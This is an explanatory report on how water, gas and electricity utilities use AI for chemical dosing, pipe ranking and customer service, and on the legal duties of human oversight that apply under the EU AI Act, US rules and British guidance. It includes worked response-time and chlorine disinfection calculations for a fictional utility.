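# Human oversight and problem reporting for AI systems in water, gas and electricity services

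## What AI does in public utilities and who can be harmed

Water, gas and electricity utilities use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that ranges from setting the chlorine dose at a treatment plant to drafting replies to customers. Most of it is machine learning, software that finds patterns in past records and uses them to predict, rank or calculate something without an engineer writing each rule. Human oversight of such a system means a person has the training, time and authority to correct it. Problem reporting is how operators, field crews and the people who depend on the service tell the utility that something is going wrong. Both matter because a household cannot switch to another water main, and an error affecting drinking water can reach thousands of homes before anyone notices it.

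### How the service works

A water utility takes raw water from a river, reservoir or well. At the treatment plant it adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together so that they settle or stick in the filters, and then a disinfectant, usually chlorine. Pumps push the treated water into a network of mains and storage tanks. The trained operators who run the plant and network monitor them from a control room, while a separate customer office reads meters, sends bills, takes calls and deals with unpaid accounts. Gas and electricity services are organized in much the same way but use different equipment. Gas operators manage pressure regulators and valves, while electricity operators manage substations and switches. Electricity networks have very little storage to cover a mistake.

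The control room uses SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) to gather readings from sensors and send commands to equipment. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (Rapp, Capener and Sowby, 2023) cites an estimate that 93% of North American water utilities have a SCADA system, so much of the routine work is already automatic. An operator enters a setpoint, the target value for a chlorine dose or a pressure, and a controller speeds up or slows down a pump to hold it. Rapp and colleagues explain that SCADA only carries out operations that someone programmed in advance, whereas AI running on top of it learns from new data and proposes new operations. With AI, the setpoint may therefore come from software instead of the operator.

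Calculations from here on use a fictional water utility, called the example utility. It serves 100,000 people through 40,000 connections and treats 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour, and its AI resets the chlorine dose every 5 minutes. One bad setpoint affects about 83 cubic metres of water before the next reset, and an error that lasts an hour affects 1,000.

### Process control

K-water, South Korea's state water corporation, has gone a long way towards letting AI run water treatment. According to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*, it finished a pilot at its Hwaseong plant in April 2022 and planned to extend the system to 43 plants by the end of 2024. Sensors measure flow and water quality, the SCADA system collects the readings, the AI calculates control values from them, and pumps and valves follow those values. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, lists the 43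 plants as established and reports that the software recalculates every one to five minutes. For coagulant, it sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, such as heavy rainfall or excessive algae, and applies a model fitted to that type. For chlorine, it uses the residual already in the water, the temperature, and predictions of how long the water will stay in the basin and how much chlorine will evaporate. The models are random forests and similar statistical methods rather than chatbots, and K-water trained them on one to three years of plant data.

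K-water argues for automation partly on grounds of speed. According to Shin, an operator who relies on laboratory tests takes more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the raw water, while the AI responds in real time. This is a reasonable argument, but the AI can deliver a bad dose as quickly as a good one.

Everyone the plant supplies is exposed to a dosing error, and infants, older people and people with weak immune systems are likely to suffer most from an infection. Cognizant's *Smarter Chlorination* (2026), which describes a company's research in simulation, explains that the margin is narrow because too little chlorine lets harmful microorganisms persist, and too much produces by-products that researchers have linked to cancer and cardiovascular disease. The by-products do harm mainly through long exposure, while microbes can make people ill within days. Coagulant errors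 are slower to become apparent because the full effect of a dosing decision takes hours and sometimes days to appear, according to an abstract on the WCW26 conference programme.

Too much chlorine in drinking water is easier to notice than too little. An operator should see a high reading within minutes, and customers may smell the chlorine if the operator misses it, but they can't taste when there is too little. If the sensor that feeds the AI is faulty, the control-room screen shows the same wrong value that the AI used, and the first sign of a problem may be a laboratory sample or a cluster of stomach complaints at a doctor's surgery.

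Harm can occur faster in gas and electricity services than in water services. A wrong switching command can immediately cut power to a neighbourhood, including to a patient on a ventilator at home, or energise a line that a crew is working on. Excess gas pressure can start fires within minutes. In such cases, customers and crews are likely to know about the problem as soon as the control room does.

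### Asset decisions

A utility can't replace all its old pipes at once, so it has to rank them. In 2026 the Suffolk County Water Authority, on Long Island in New York, turned to AI for this. WSHU's *Suffolk County Water Authority uses AI to prevent water main breaks* describes a two-year, $135,000 contract with BlueConduit, a firm that makes predictive models for water systems. The model uses the authority's records on 6,100 miles of mains: past breaks, pipe age and material, soil chemistry, weather and land use. It estimates the probability that a main will break (the likelihood-of-failure score) and what a break would do to the neighbourhood (the consequence-of-failure score). Staff can raise the priority of a main beside a hospital, school, nursing home or dialysis centre. They then use the results to plan which mains to replace each year.

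The contract costs $67,500 a year and a repair costs between $6,000 and $10,000, so the authority recovers the fee if it prevents roughly seven to eleven of its 500 or so annual breaks. Its own engineer puts the number at seven to ten. Either range is a small share of the annual total, but the calculation doesn't show how many breaks have been avoided.

An error in the ranking harms people on a street it passed over, who lose water or have their basements flooded months or years later. Nobody can easily tell whether the model was wrong or a low-risk pipe happened to fail. The consequence score only accounts for places that someone has entered, so it may miss a person who runs a dialysis machine in a rented flat even though it includes dialysis centres. Field crews are best placed to notice a bad ranking early, because they dig up pipes and can compare what they find with what the model predicted.

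*Agentic AI In The Water Sector* (Dhanasekar and Moskovitz, 2026) reports that VA SYD, a regional utility in southern Sweden, uses AI to analyse flow data and rank suspected leaks by probability and impact. The paper draws on a case study from the supplier, Siemens. If the software points to the wrong spot, the crew finds out on the day it digs, but a leak ranked too low can run for months.

### Customer decisions

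Utilities' customer offices can use AI to sort incoming calls, draft answers, flag unusual bills and predict who will fall behind on payments. The most serious use is a score that helps choose which accounts to disconnect. Rapp and colleagues guessed that utilities would use generative AI, the kind that writes text, in customer service before they used it to run infrastructure. Octopus Energy, a British electricity and gas supplier, is an example consistent with that guess. It began using a language model to draft replies to customers' emails in 2023.

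The harm falls on individual households, usually those least able to absorb it. A wrong bill takes money from them within a billing period, and a wrong disconnection leaves them without water, heating or light the same day. The fastest harm comes from a misdirected call, when someone who reports a smell of gas gets an automated answer about tariffs. In each case the household is likely to notice before the utility does, because the utility has already sent the bill or closed the call. Tenants are even worse placed if the landlord holds the account, because the warning letters go to the landlord and the tenant learns of the problem only when the water stops.

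Utilities also learn about bad water from customer calls. If an AI system files complaints about taste under "general enquiry", the utility can miss a dosing error at the plant that puts public health at risk.

### Systems that advise and systems that act

The danger of a wrong calculation depends heavily on whether a person checks it before it moves a valve. Under prior approval (engineers also say "human in the loop"), the AI's proposed action takes effect only after a person accepts it. Under supervision ("human on the loop"), the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. An override is a person's decision to reject, change or reverse what the AI proposed or did. A fallback is the tested way of running the service without the AI, with conventional automation or by hand.

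Some AI products only advise operators. WaterWorld's *Usalco launches digital solutions division to expand AI-driven water treatment optimization* reports, from the company's announcement, that Usalco's Virtual Jar lets operators model the effect of a chemical dose before changing it. The K-water plants leave much less to operators. A presentation summary published by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in chemical dosing rates at the Hwaseong plant as minimal. The plant can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day, more than ten times the flow of the example utility, and its 25 employees work in teams of four. Each team has to divide its time between supervising the AI and the rest of its work.

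A system can also move from advising operators to acting without them. In August 2024 the Korean company SK Ecoplant announced that its AI, which had only suggested actions to the operators of its wastewater plants and incinerators, would carry them out without operator intervention, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*. Such a change alters the operator's job even if the model stays the same.

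A software check, sometimes proposed as a middle course, does not replace prior approval, because no person has accepted the result. The Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* describes a Korean research institute's demonstration, announced in December 2025, in which seven models predict coagulant doses every hour and a digital twin (a simulated copy of the plant) tests each prediction before the real plant uses it. This test can catch doses that the simulation shows to be wrong.

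Utilities can also use chatbots and agents built on language models. A chatbot answers questions in ordinary language. *AI-Augmented Water Quality Event Response* (Mounce, Mounce and Boxall, 2025) explains that developers can reduce invented facts by having the chatbot retrieve relevant passages from a utility's own documents before it answers. An agent plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal that someone gives it, using other software, potentially including SCADA. Dhanasekar and Moskovitz describe two hypothetical agents. One predicts a rise in load at a wastewater plant, increases the air supply in advance while electricity is cheap, and logs its reasons for a manager. The other misreads a sensor, mistakes the reading for firefighting demand, and opens a valve that drains a tank. They recommend requiring human sign-off at first, then allowing the agent to act within limits,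 such as changing a chemical dose by up to 10% without asking. That limit protects people only if staff measure the 10% from a fixed baseline, because twelve increases in a row, each 10% above the last dose, would triple the dose.

The research so far supports caution about letting language models do the arithmetic. Mounce and colleagues describe how other researchers tested a group of cooperating agents on two benchmark models of water networks. The agents were numerically imprecise when they reasoned in natural language, and connecting them to calculation tools made them more reliable.

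AI that only gives advice can also cause harm. Hodgins (2025) lists several working examples in *The Water Research Foundation Update*, including a chatbot called "What Would Jerry Do", which answers questions about chlorine residuals from operators of small well-water systems in Georgia. It draws on a two-hour interview with Jerry and on published literature. The chatbot does not control any equipment, but an operator working alone who follows a wrong answer will still put the wrong dose in the water.

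### How far adoption has gone

Rapp and colleagues provide a careful baseline for the United States, though it is now several years old. They used the federal register of drinking-water systems to identify 493 utilities serving at least 100,000 people, invited 366 of them to an online survey, and received 49 valid responses, a response rate of 13%. Twelve utilities (24%) had used AI in some form, but none had a fully integrated, continuing application. Of the other 37 utilities, 25 planned to use it or thought they might within five years. The journal received the manuscript in May 2022, so the responses predate ChatGPT. With a sample this small, the usual margin of error reaches about 13 percentage points, and some respondents may have had AI inside a product without knowing it. One respondent worried that AI would keep people from learning to do their jobs in an emergency if the system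 went down, which is an objection to using AI without a practised fallback.

No later survey repeats that method. The evidence for 2025 and 2026 comes from individual deployments, opinion surveys and suppliers' figures, which do not measure the same thing.

AI now controls real plants, including at K-water. *Hybrid data and knowledge driven approach for determining coagulant dosing*, a 2025 journal paper, reports that a working drinking-water plant used about 28% less coagulant after installing the dosing system it describes. The paper compares 2023 with 2021, so a difference in the raw water between those years could account for part of the saving. K-water claims savings of $6.79 million a year and "zero human error", but it is judging its own system, which it also promotes abroad. Neither figure shows how often the AI chose a wrong dose or how often an operator stepped in.

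Suppliers' accounts warrant more caution. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* describes an AI that changes coagulant setpoints by itself at a municipal plant, within limits that operators manage. The company claims that chemical costs fell by 13% and that response time fell from 12 hours to 1, a cut it gives as 95% but which is actually 92%. Gadget's *Water management needs AI* reports that Xylem, a large water technology company, estimated that around 15% of large utilities worldwide used AI and forecast 30% by 2026. A later article on Xylem's site, *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI. They're setting the standard* (Alexander and Edwards, 2026), cites 107 utility-led initiatives that the research firm Bluefield documented in 2025, but this count gives little indication of how many are in daily use.

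Sources closer to the utilities describe more hesitant adoption. The Water Research Foundation, a research cooperative funded by utilities, is running a project on AI adoption with 23 of them, and Hodgins reports pilots with no path to scale and tools that staff adopted without shared governance. One participant said, "We're experimenting but not scaling." *Diving into AI* (Borgomeo, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) finds few examples of water-quality AI that decision-makers have used. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026) calls AI adoption "almost nonexistent", based on a survey of 100 professionals. These findings are compatible with K-water's 43 plants, since only a few organisations have gone very far.

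Utilities' internal rules lag behind even this modest use of AI. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) surveyed 2,171 water professionals between 21 September and 31 October 2025 (Water Finance & Management, *Familiar issues top AWWA's State of the Water Industry report*). AWWA's *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026) reports that 56% of respondents expected some benefit from generative AI and 49% said they had no policy governing the use of AI. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for the whole sector. On 30 September 2026, Water Online's *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector* still described its contributors' guide to safe and responsible use of AI by water utilities as forthcoming.

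## Which legal duties of oversight apply to a utility's AI system

A utility with no policy on AI still has legal duties when it uses AI, and many of them are older than the technology. Which ones apply depends on where the utility operates, who owns it, what the system is for and what happens when it fails. Managers should answer these questions separately for each system:

1. What is the system for, according to the supplier's manuals and sales material, and what does the utility actually use it for?
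2. If it failed or gave a wrong output, could it hurt someone before separate equipment stopped it?
3. Which general rules already govern the task, such as water-quality limits, operator certification or licence conditions? They apply whether a person or software does the work.
4. Does a law written for AI add anything?
5. Did the utility build the system, buy it or alter it, and when did it go into service?

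### The high-risk test in the European Union

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, reserves most of its oversight duties for "high-risk" AI. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, or because its use is listed in Annex III. For utilities, the important entry in Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explain how the Commission interprets that entry.

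Under the draft, a system is high-risk only if it meets three conditions, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing:

- its intended use is as a safety component;
- that use concerns the management and operation of one of the listed services;
- the utility using it is a designated "critical entity".

Almost any AI system in a plant or network concerns the supply of water, gas or electricity, so which oversight duties apply usually depends on designation and on the meaning of "safety component".

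Designation comes from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (European Union, 2022), which defines a critical entity as a public or private body that a member state has identified as such. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify these entities and must notify each one, so a utility should be able to find out quickly whether it has been designated. Making high-risk status depend on designation means that the same dosing software could be high-risk in a designated city utility but not in the small utility next door, even though both supply drinking water. This condition may also be open to challenge, because Annex III doesn't mention designation, and the directive defines critical infrastructure by whether an essential service needs it. McCann FitzGerald note that a utility need not tell a supplier that it is a critical entity. It can instead require high-risk compliance in its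 procurement documents.

A safety component, in the draft, directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would lead to physical harm or property damage. McCann FitzGerald list six functions that qualify:

- watching for situations that could directly injure people or cause damage;
- detecting maintenance needs that would directly threaten the infrastructure if nobody dealt with them;
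- shielding the infrastructure itself so that no physical harm occurs;
- keeping a potential harm within bounds;
- reducing the effects of harm once it has happened;
- running or supervising another system that has a safety function.

Systems that only inform, organise or optimise fall outside, and so do systems that serve cybersecurity alone.

A utility can't avoid the high-risk class by having an operator approve every action. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the draft treats human involvement as irrelevant to classification because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Instead, the law requires human involvement once a system is classed as high-risk. A disclaimer forbidding high-risk uses doesn't settle the classification either if the supplier's marketing encourages them. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some Annex III systems, such as those that perform a narrow procedural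 task or prepare material for a later assessment. McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to be of little use here, since a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than prepare material.

These guidelines are still a draft. The consultation was due to close on 23 June 2026, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives a later date of 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, but none appears to have been adopted by mid-October. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still start from it, so a utility that departs from it should keep a record of its reasons.

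### The Commission's examples

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of its AI Act help service, sorts examples from the utilities like this:

| Service | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | A pressure sensor in a water-pressure monitoring system; prediction of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | None given |
| Gas | None given | Prediction of pipeline maintenance needs, where separate safety systems keep working |
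| Heating | None given | Patrol robots that can detect problems but not act on them |
| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown; protection of a site's perimeter | Outage warnings to the control centre; anomaly detection for an operator to check; forecasts of demand or grid imbalance; checks on photographs of installed meters; cybersecurity monitoring |

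The outage warning is the most useful of these examples because many utilities have a similar system. The AI predicts an outage and alerts the control centre, where an operator may switch loads to prevent it. The Commission does not class it as high-risk because it is one precaution among several, it does not act by itself, and a false alarm would not cause an outage. The last reason does not account for missed warnings, which could contribute to an outage that operators would have prevented if they had not come to rely on the system.

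Other examples are hard to reconcile with each other. The Commission treats a pressure sensor as high-risk even though it only measures, but excludes the patrol robot because it only detects. Anomaly detection on the electricity grid appears among both the high-risk and the excluded examples, with very similar wording. The difference seems to be that the high-risk version supports decisions about critical functions, but an operator who checks an anomaly on a grid may well be making such a decision. The Commission also accepts that a faulty forecast of grid imbalance could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, yet it excludes the forecast because it sees no direct link to harm.

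Pipe-ranking models like the one in Suffolk County would probably not be classed as high-risk in Europe. They resemble the gas-pipeline example because a wrong ranking leaves the utility's other safeguards in place. But detecting maintenance needs is one of the six safety functions, so the classification could change if the utility stopped inspecting the mains that the model ranked as safe.

### An unlisted case: chlorine dosing

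None of the published examples covers an AI system that sets a chlorine dose. Such a system protects health, but too little chlorine in the water does not damage the pipes, pumps or tanks. Whether the system is a safety component therefore depends on how literally one reads "physical integrity".

A narrow reading would not count a dosing system as a safety component, because the draft's wording is about protecting infrastructure and a dosing system protects the people who drink the water. Recital 55 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, also describes safety components as systems that are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. The Commission follows this idea when it compares one of its road-traffic examples to an emergency button, whereas dosing is part of a treatment plant's normal work. A supplier could add that its product is meant to save chemicals.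 Under recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the provider determines a system's intended purpose, and systems meant solely to optimise performance have no safety function.

One argument for including it is that the same recital 55 refers to protecting the physical integrity of infrastructure or the health and safety of persons. The Commission's sewage example also supports inclusion, because it depends on the effect on drinking water. The amended law is stronger evidence. Under Article 3(14), a component is now a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure can endanger health and safety. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation or automation, but Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion where a failure "would endanger health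 and safety". The European Union adopted this text on 8 July, seven weeks after the draft guidelines, and wrote the optimisation rule for the whole Act, not just for regulated products.

DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) illustrates the amended test with two industrial systems. One optimises energy use and wastes some energy if it fails, so it may not be safety-related. The other detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown. A chlorine system's failures are more like those of the second, even if its sales brochure makes it resemble the first.

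The broader reading is better because the amended articles take precedence over both the draft guidelines and the recitals. A designated utility whose AI sets the chlorine dose should treat it as high-risk unless separate equipment would stop unsafe water from leaving the plant. With such equipment, a failure of the AI might only waste water, and the gas pipeline becomes a good comparison. But the equipment has to be independent of the AI, because if the shutdown relies on the same chlorine sensor, one faulty reading will make both fail.

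Wrongly leaving the system out of the high-risk category can also cost a utility more than wrongly including it. Including it means paying for training, logs and documents, most of which the utility ought to have anyway, while leaving it out risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a large company, the higher figure applies, though member states decide to what extent public bodies can be fined.

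The high-risk list may change. Addleshaw Goddard report that the Commission reviewed it on 22 May and concluded that it was too early to amend it, but noted proposals to extend the infrastructure entry to systems integral to reliability and continuity. That wording could make pump scheduling and some of the grid forecasts high-risk.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The AI Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, here the utility, which uses it. Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and the setting. It can build these measures into the product or specify them for the utility to put in place. The people who oversee the system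 must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, over other evidence;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- stop it, with a button or a similar procedure, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

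The provider and the utility have to agree before installation what the "safe state" is for chlorine dosing, meaning what the pump will do after the system stops. Shutting off the pump ends disinfection of the water, and holding the last dose is safe only if that dose was right.

Under Article 26, the utility must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. At a treatment plant, this duty extends to the sensors. The utility must monitor the system and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, which for the example utility covers about 52,000 chlorine resets. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

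If the utility has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay and stop using the system until the risk is resolved. Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines. Article 26 doesn't mention a fallback, but a utility needs one to keep supplying safe water while a dosing system is suspended.

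Neither article requires prior approval or sets staff numbers for AI that controls a water, gas or electricity supply. A plant can let the AI act by itself under effective supervision, but the utility and its regulator have to decide what counts as effective.

A utility that develops its own system and puts it into service takes on the provider's duties as well. So does a utility that buys an ordinary system and changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk, for example by letting a tool that advised on chemical costs control disinfection. Under the amended Article 25, the original supplier must then hand over technical documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The supplier does not have these duties if it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, so buyers should check for that clause before they sign.

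The Act gives customers and their advocates fewer safeguards for infrastructure systems than for many other high-risk systems. Public bodies must assess the effect of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights, but Article 27 exempts infrastructure systems. Providers register these systems at national level, so they don't appear in the public EU database.

Article 4 already requires providers and deployers to support the AI literacy of staff who work with any AI system a utility uses, whatever its class. Since July, it has also specified that they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of knowledge.

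### When the European duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Union postponed the original dates, 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

Systems already on the market or in service when the rules begin are largely exempt. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to them only if their design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers a type and model of system rather than individual units, so a supplier that lawfully sold one unit before December 2027 can keep selling identical ones without meeting the new requirements. A utility could therefore buy a new system in 2029 that has none of the oversight features in Article 14.

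A separate deadline applies to high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. Suppose the example utility starts using a dosing AI in March 2027 and never alters it. These duties may never apply to that system if the utility is a private company, but they apply by August 2030 if it is a city department. The Act doesn't define "public authority", so a city-owned company can't be certain which rule applies, and it would be sensible to plan for 2030.

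The regulation doesn't define a significant design change in terms a plant manager could apply directly. Replacing a worn sensor with the same model surely doesn't count. A software update that lets the AI deliver doses it used to recommend probably does, since it changes both the system's autonomy and the operator's job. Meanwhile, EU drinking-water law still requires member states to ensure that tap water is wholesome and clean.

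### Binding rules in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so the binding duties come mainly from rules for the service itself. For drinking water, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues these rules under the Safe Drinking Water Act, and most states enforce them. A water system that uses surface water can't let the disinfectant level in water entering its network fall below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. The example utility supplies 4,000 cubic metres of water in that time. The rule applies whether an operator, a simple controller or an AI chose the dose.

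Federal rules also require qualified personnel to operate these systems. Under the EPA's 1999 guidelines for state certification programmes, everyone who makes process-control decisions about water quality or quantity that affect public health must hold a certificate, and a designated certified operator must be available on every shift. These requirements are the closest thing in American water law to a duty of human oversight, but they assume that a person makes the decisions. If an AI resets the dose every five minutes, the utility must be able to name the certified operator responsible for those resets, and a state inspector could reasonably ask whether that operator can change them in practice.

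State utility commissions regulate the rates and service of investor-owned utilities and can order them to hand over information, but they often have no authority over city-owned utilities. Some states are also beginning to legislate on AI. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, for example, requires those who deploy AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework.

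Connecticut officials are still trying to find out what AI the state's utilities use. On 13 October 2026, Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman petitioned the Public Utilities Regulatory Authority (PURA) for a review. The petition urges PURA to make utilities report the full scope of their AI systems, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI*. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) mistakenly describes the request in places as a review of PURA's own AI. Keller (2026) reports in the legal news service Law360 that the petition covers electricity, gas and water, and cites statements by the energy companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools.

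The petitioners want details of each AI system used in areas from customer service to metering and power-plant maintenance, including the level of human oversight, the protocols that govern its use and the outside vendors involved. No decision by PURA is known so far. A utility elsewhere could use the same list to inventory its own AI systems, because it can't show a regulator who oversees a system it hasn't recorded.

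### Federal agencies and voluntary guidance

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which imposes duties of human oversight on federal agencies only. They must test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train the people who run it and keep it under suitable human oversight. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it performs safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure.

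Some power suppliers are federal agencies. OMB uses a statutory definition of "agency" that includes government corporations, so by its wording it covers the Tennessee Valley Authority. It also covers the Bonneville Power Administration and the three other power marketing administrations, because they are part of the Department of Energy. OMB's requirements do not bind investor-owned companies or city utilities that buy electricity from these agencies.

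Utilities don't have to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. NIST is preparing a version of its AI risk framework, called a profile, for infrastructure operators. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note dated 7 April, proposes that the profile address predictable behaviour, explanations of outputs and fail-safe operation. One example is an optimisation system that keeps working at a reduced level in bad conditions and alerts human supervisors. The two-page note gives no date for the full profile. It sets no requirements, so utilities can't claim to comply with it, but they can use it to question suppliers, for example about how a product has behaved outside the conditions it was tested in. Anyone relying on the note should check whether NIST has since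 published a draft.

### Great Britain

Ofgem, which regulates gas and electricity in Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector in May 2025. It is organised around safety, security, fairness and environmental sustainability, and recommends good practice in governance, risk management and staff competence. The guidance creates no new legal duties, so ignoring it is not in itself a breach. It is meant to help companies meet their existing duties under their licences and under safety, consumer and data protection law.

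Ofgem's guidance does not cover water. In England and Wales, a water company answers to the Drinking Water Inspectorate for the quality of its tap water, including water treated with the help of AI.

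## Designing human intervention in systems that control supply

The AI Act requires effective oversight, but its form can differ between actions of the same system. For example, an operator may let software adjust the chlorine dose all day but want to approve any change that brings the dose close to the minimum.

### Choosing an arrangement for each action

The choice between supervision, prior approval and an automatic fallback depends on how much harm a wrong action could do, whether staff could reverse it, and how soon the harm would reach someone. Supervision is enough for actions that do little harm at first and that staff can undo. Prior approval suits actions with serious or lasting effects, if it is safe to wait. If harm would occur before anyone could respond, the utility needs an automatic fallback. This is conventional equipment that puts the plant into a safe condition and then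 alerts the operator.

When it is unclear whether an AI system should need human approval for an action, managers can often decide by asking what would happen if nobody answered the request. If the AI proposes a lower chlorine dose and the operator is busy, the dose stays the same and the water remains safe. But if a controller needs permission to close a valve against a flood, the basement will fill with water while the request is waiting.

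The table applies this to the example utility and to similar decisions in gas and electricity. The contact tank gives chlorine time to disinfect the water before it leaves the plant.

| Action | Harm if the action is wrong | Can staff reverse it? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small chlorine change within fixed limits | Little, and only after an hour or more | Yes, at the next reset | Supervision |
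| Chlorine change outside those limits | Poorly disinfected water reaches homes in 90 minutes | Only until the water leaves the plant | Prior approval; with nobody on duty, the controller refuses the change |
| Moving pumping to hours when electricity is cheap | Low pressure after some hours | Yes | Supervision |
| Closing the contact tank's outlet when chlorine is too low | Stored water runs down over hours | Yes | Automatic fallback |
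| Shutting off gas when pressure is too high | Homes lose heating | Slowly, because engineers must visit each home | Automatic fallback, since a fire could start within minutes |
| Re-energising a power line after a fault | Someone touching the line could die at once | No | Prior approval, after the crew confirms that the line is clear |

It makes more sense for operators to check only the few changes that fall outside the limits than to approve every change. The example utility's AI resets the chlorine dose 288 times a day. If an operator spent two minutes checking each reset, the checks would take 9.6 hours a day, and most operators would soon accept the resets without looking.

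On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies from North America, Europe and New Zealand published joint guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The agencies advise utilities to limit AI's active control of such equipment without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. If the AI only advises, they suggest passing its recommendations through the utility's existing process for approving changes. The guidance is voluntary and gives no response times, so each utility has to calculate its own.

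### The time test

Supervision protects people only if someone can detect a problem, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

The example utility adds chlorine where water enters a contact tank that holds 2,000 cubic metres. At a flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour, the water would stay for two hours if it all moved through at the same pace, but some of it takes a shorter path. Engineers allow for this with a baffling factor, here 0.5:

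2,000 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000 = 1 hour, or 60 minutes of contact

About nine-tenths of the water stays for at least 60 minutes. The first customer is another 30 minutes away, so badly dosed water takes about 90 minutes to reach a tap. The other tenth leaves sooner, so small amounts will arrive earlier, which is a good reason not to plan on using the full 90 minutes.

The utility then adds up its own response, in minutes:

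| Step | Staffed shift | Unstaffed night |
|---|---|---|
| Detect: three low readings, five minutes apart, set off an alarm | 15 | 15 |
| Travel: the on-call operator reaches the plant | 0 | 45 |
| Decide: the operator confirms the reading with a hand-held test | 15 | 15 |
| Act: the operator closes the tank's outlet and checks that it has closed | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 95 |

The staffed response fits within 90 minutes, but the night response takes five minutes too long, and in that time 83 cubic metres of poorly disinfected water pass the first customer. Flow is usually lower at night, which would allow more time, though a burst main or a large fire could raise it. The utility could staff the plant at night or let the on-call operator close the outlet remotely. An automatic fallback is more dependable because it doesn't need a clear road or a working phone.

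These figures assume that the chlorine analyser sits just after the dosing point. If the only analyser were at the tank's outlet, it would detect the problem about an hour later, and the staffed response would take 110 minutes. At a higher flow of 1,500 cubic metres an hour, the contact time would fall to 40 minutes and the trip to the first customer to 20, leaving the staffed response just 10 minutes to spare. Utilities should therefore run the test at the highest flow they expect.

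A fault on an electricity line can kill someone or destroy equipment in less than a second, and the network has no equivalent of the contact tank to give people time to intervene. Protective relays therefore disconnect the line, and people deal with the consequences afterwards.

### Checking the chlorine

Whether a low dose matters depends on CT, which is the chlorine concentration (C) in milligrams per litre multiplied by the contact time (T) in minutes. A lower concentration can disinfect just as well if it has longer to act. Operators measure the concentration at the tank's outlet because the water uses up some chlorine as it passes through.

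The EPA publishes tables of the CT needed to inactivate Giardia, a parasite that causes diarrhoea and resists chlorine better than most bacteria. The tables count in logs: 1-log inactivation leaves 10% of the parasites able to infect someone, 2-log leaves 1% and 3-log leaves 0.1%. American rules require 3-log protection for surface water from filtration and disinfection together. Suppose the state credits the example utility's filters with 2-log, so that chlorine has to provide the remaining 1-log. With water at 10 °C and a pH of 7.5, a fall in chlorine from 1.0 to 0.5 milligrams per litre has this effect:

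| Chlorine at the outlet | CT achieved | CT required for 1-log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 mg/L | 1.0 × 60 = 60 | 45 | Passes |
| 0.5 mg/L | 0.5 × 60 = 30 | 43 | Fails |

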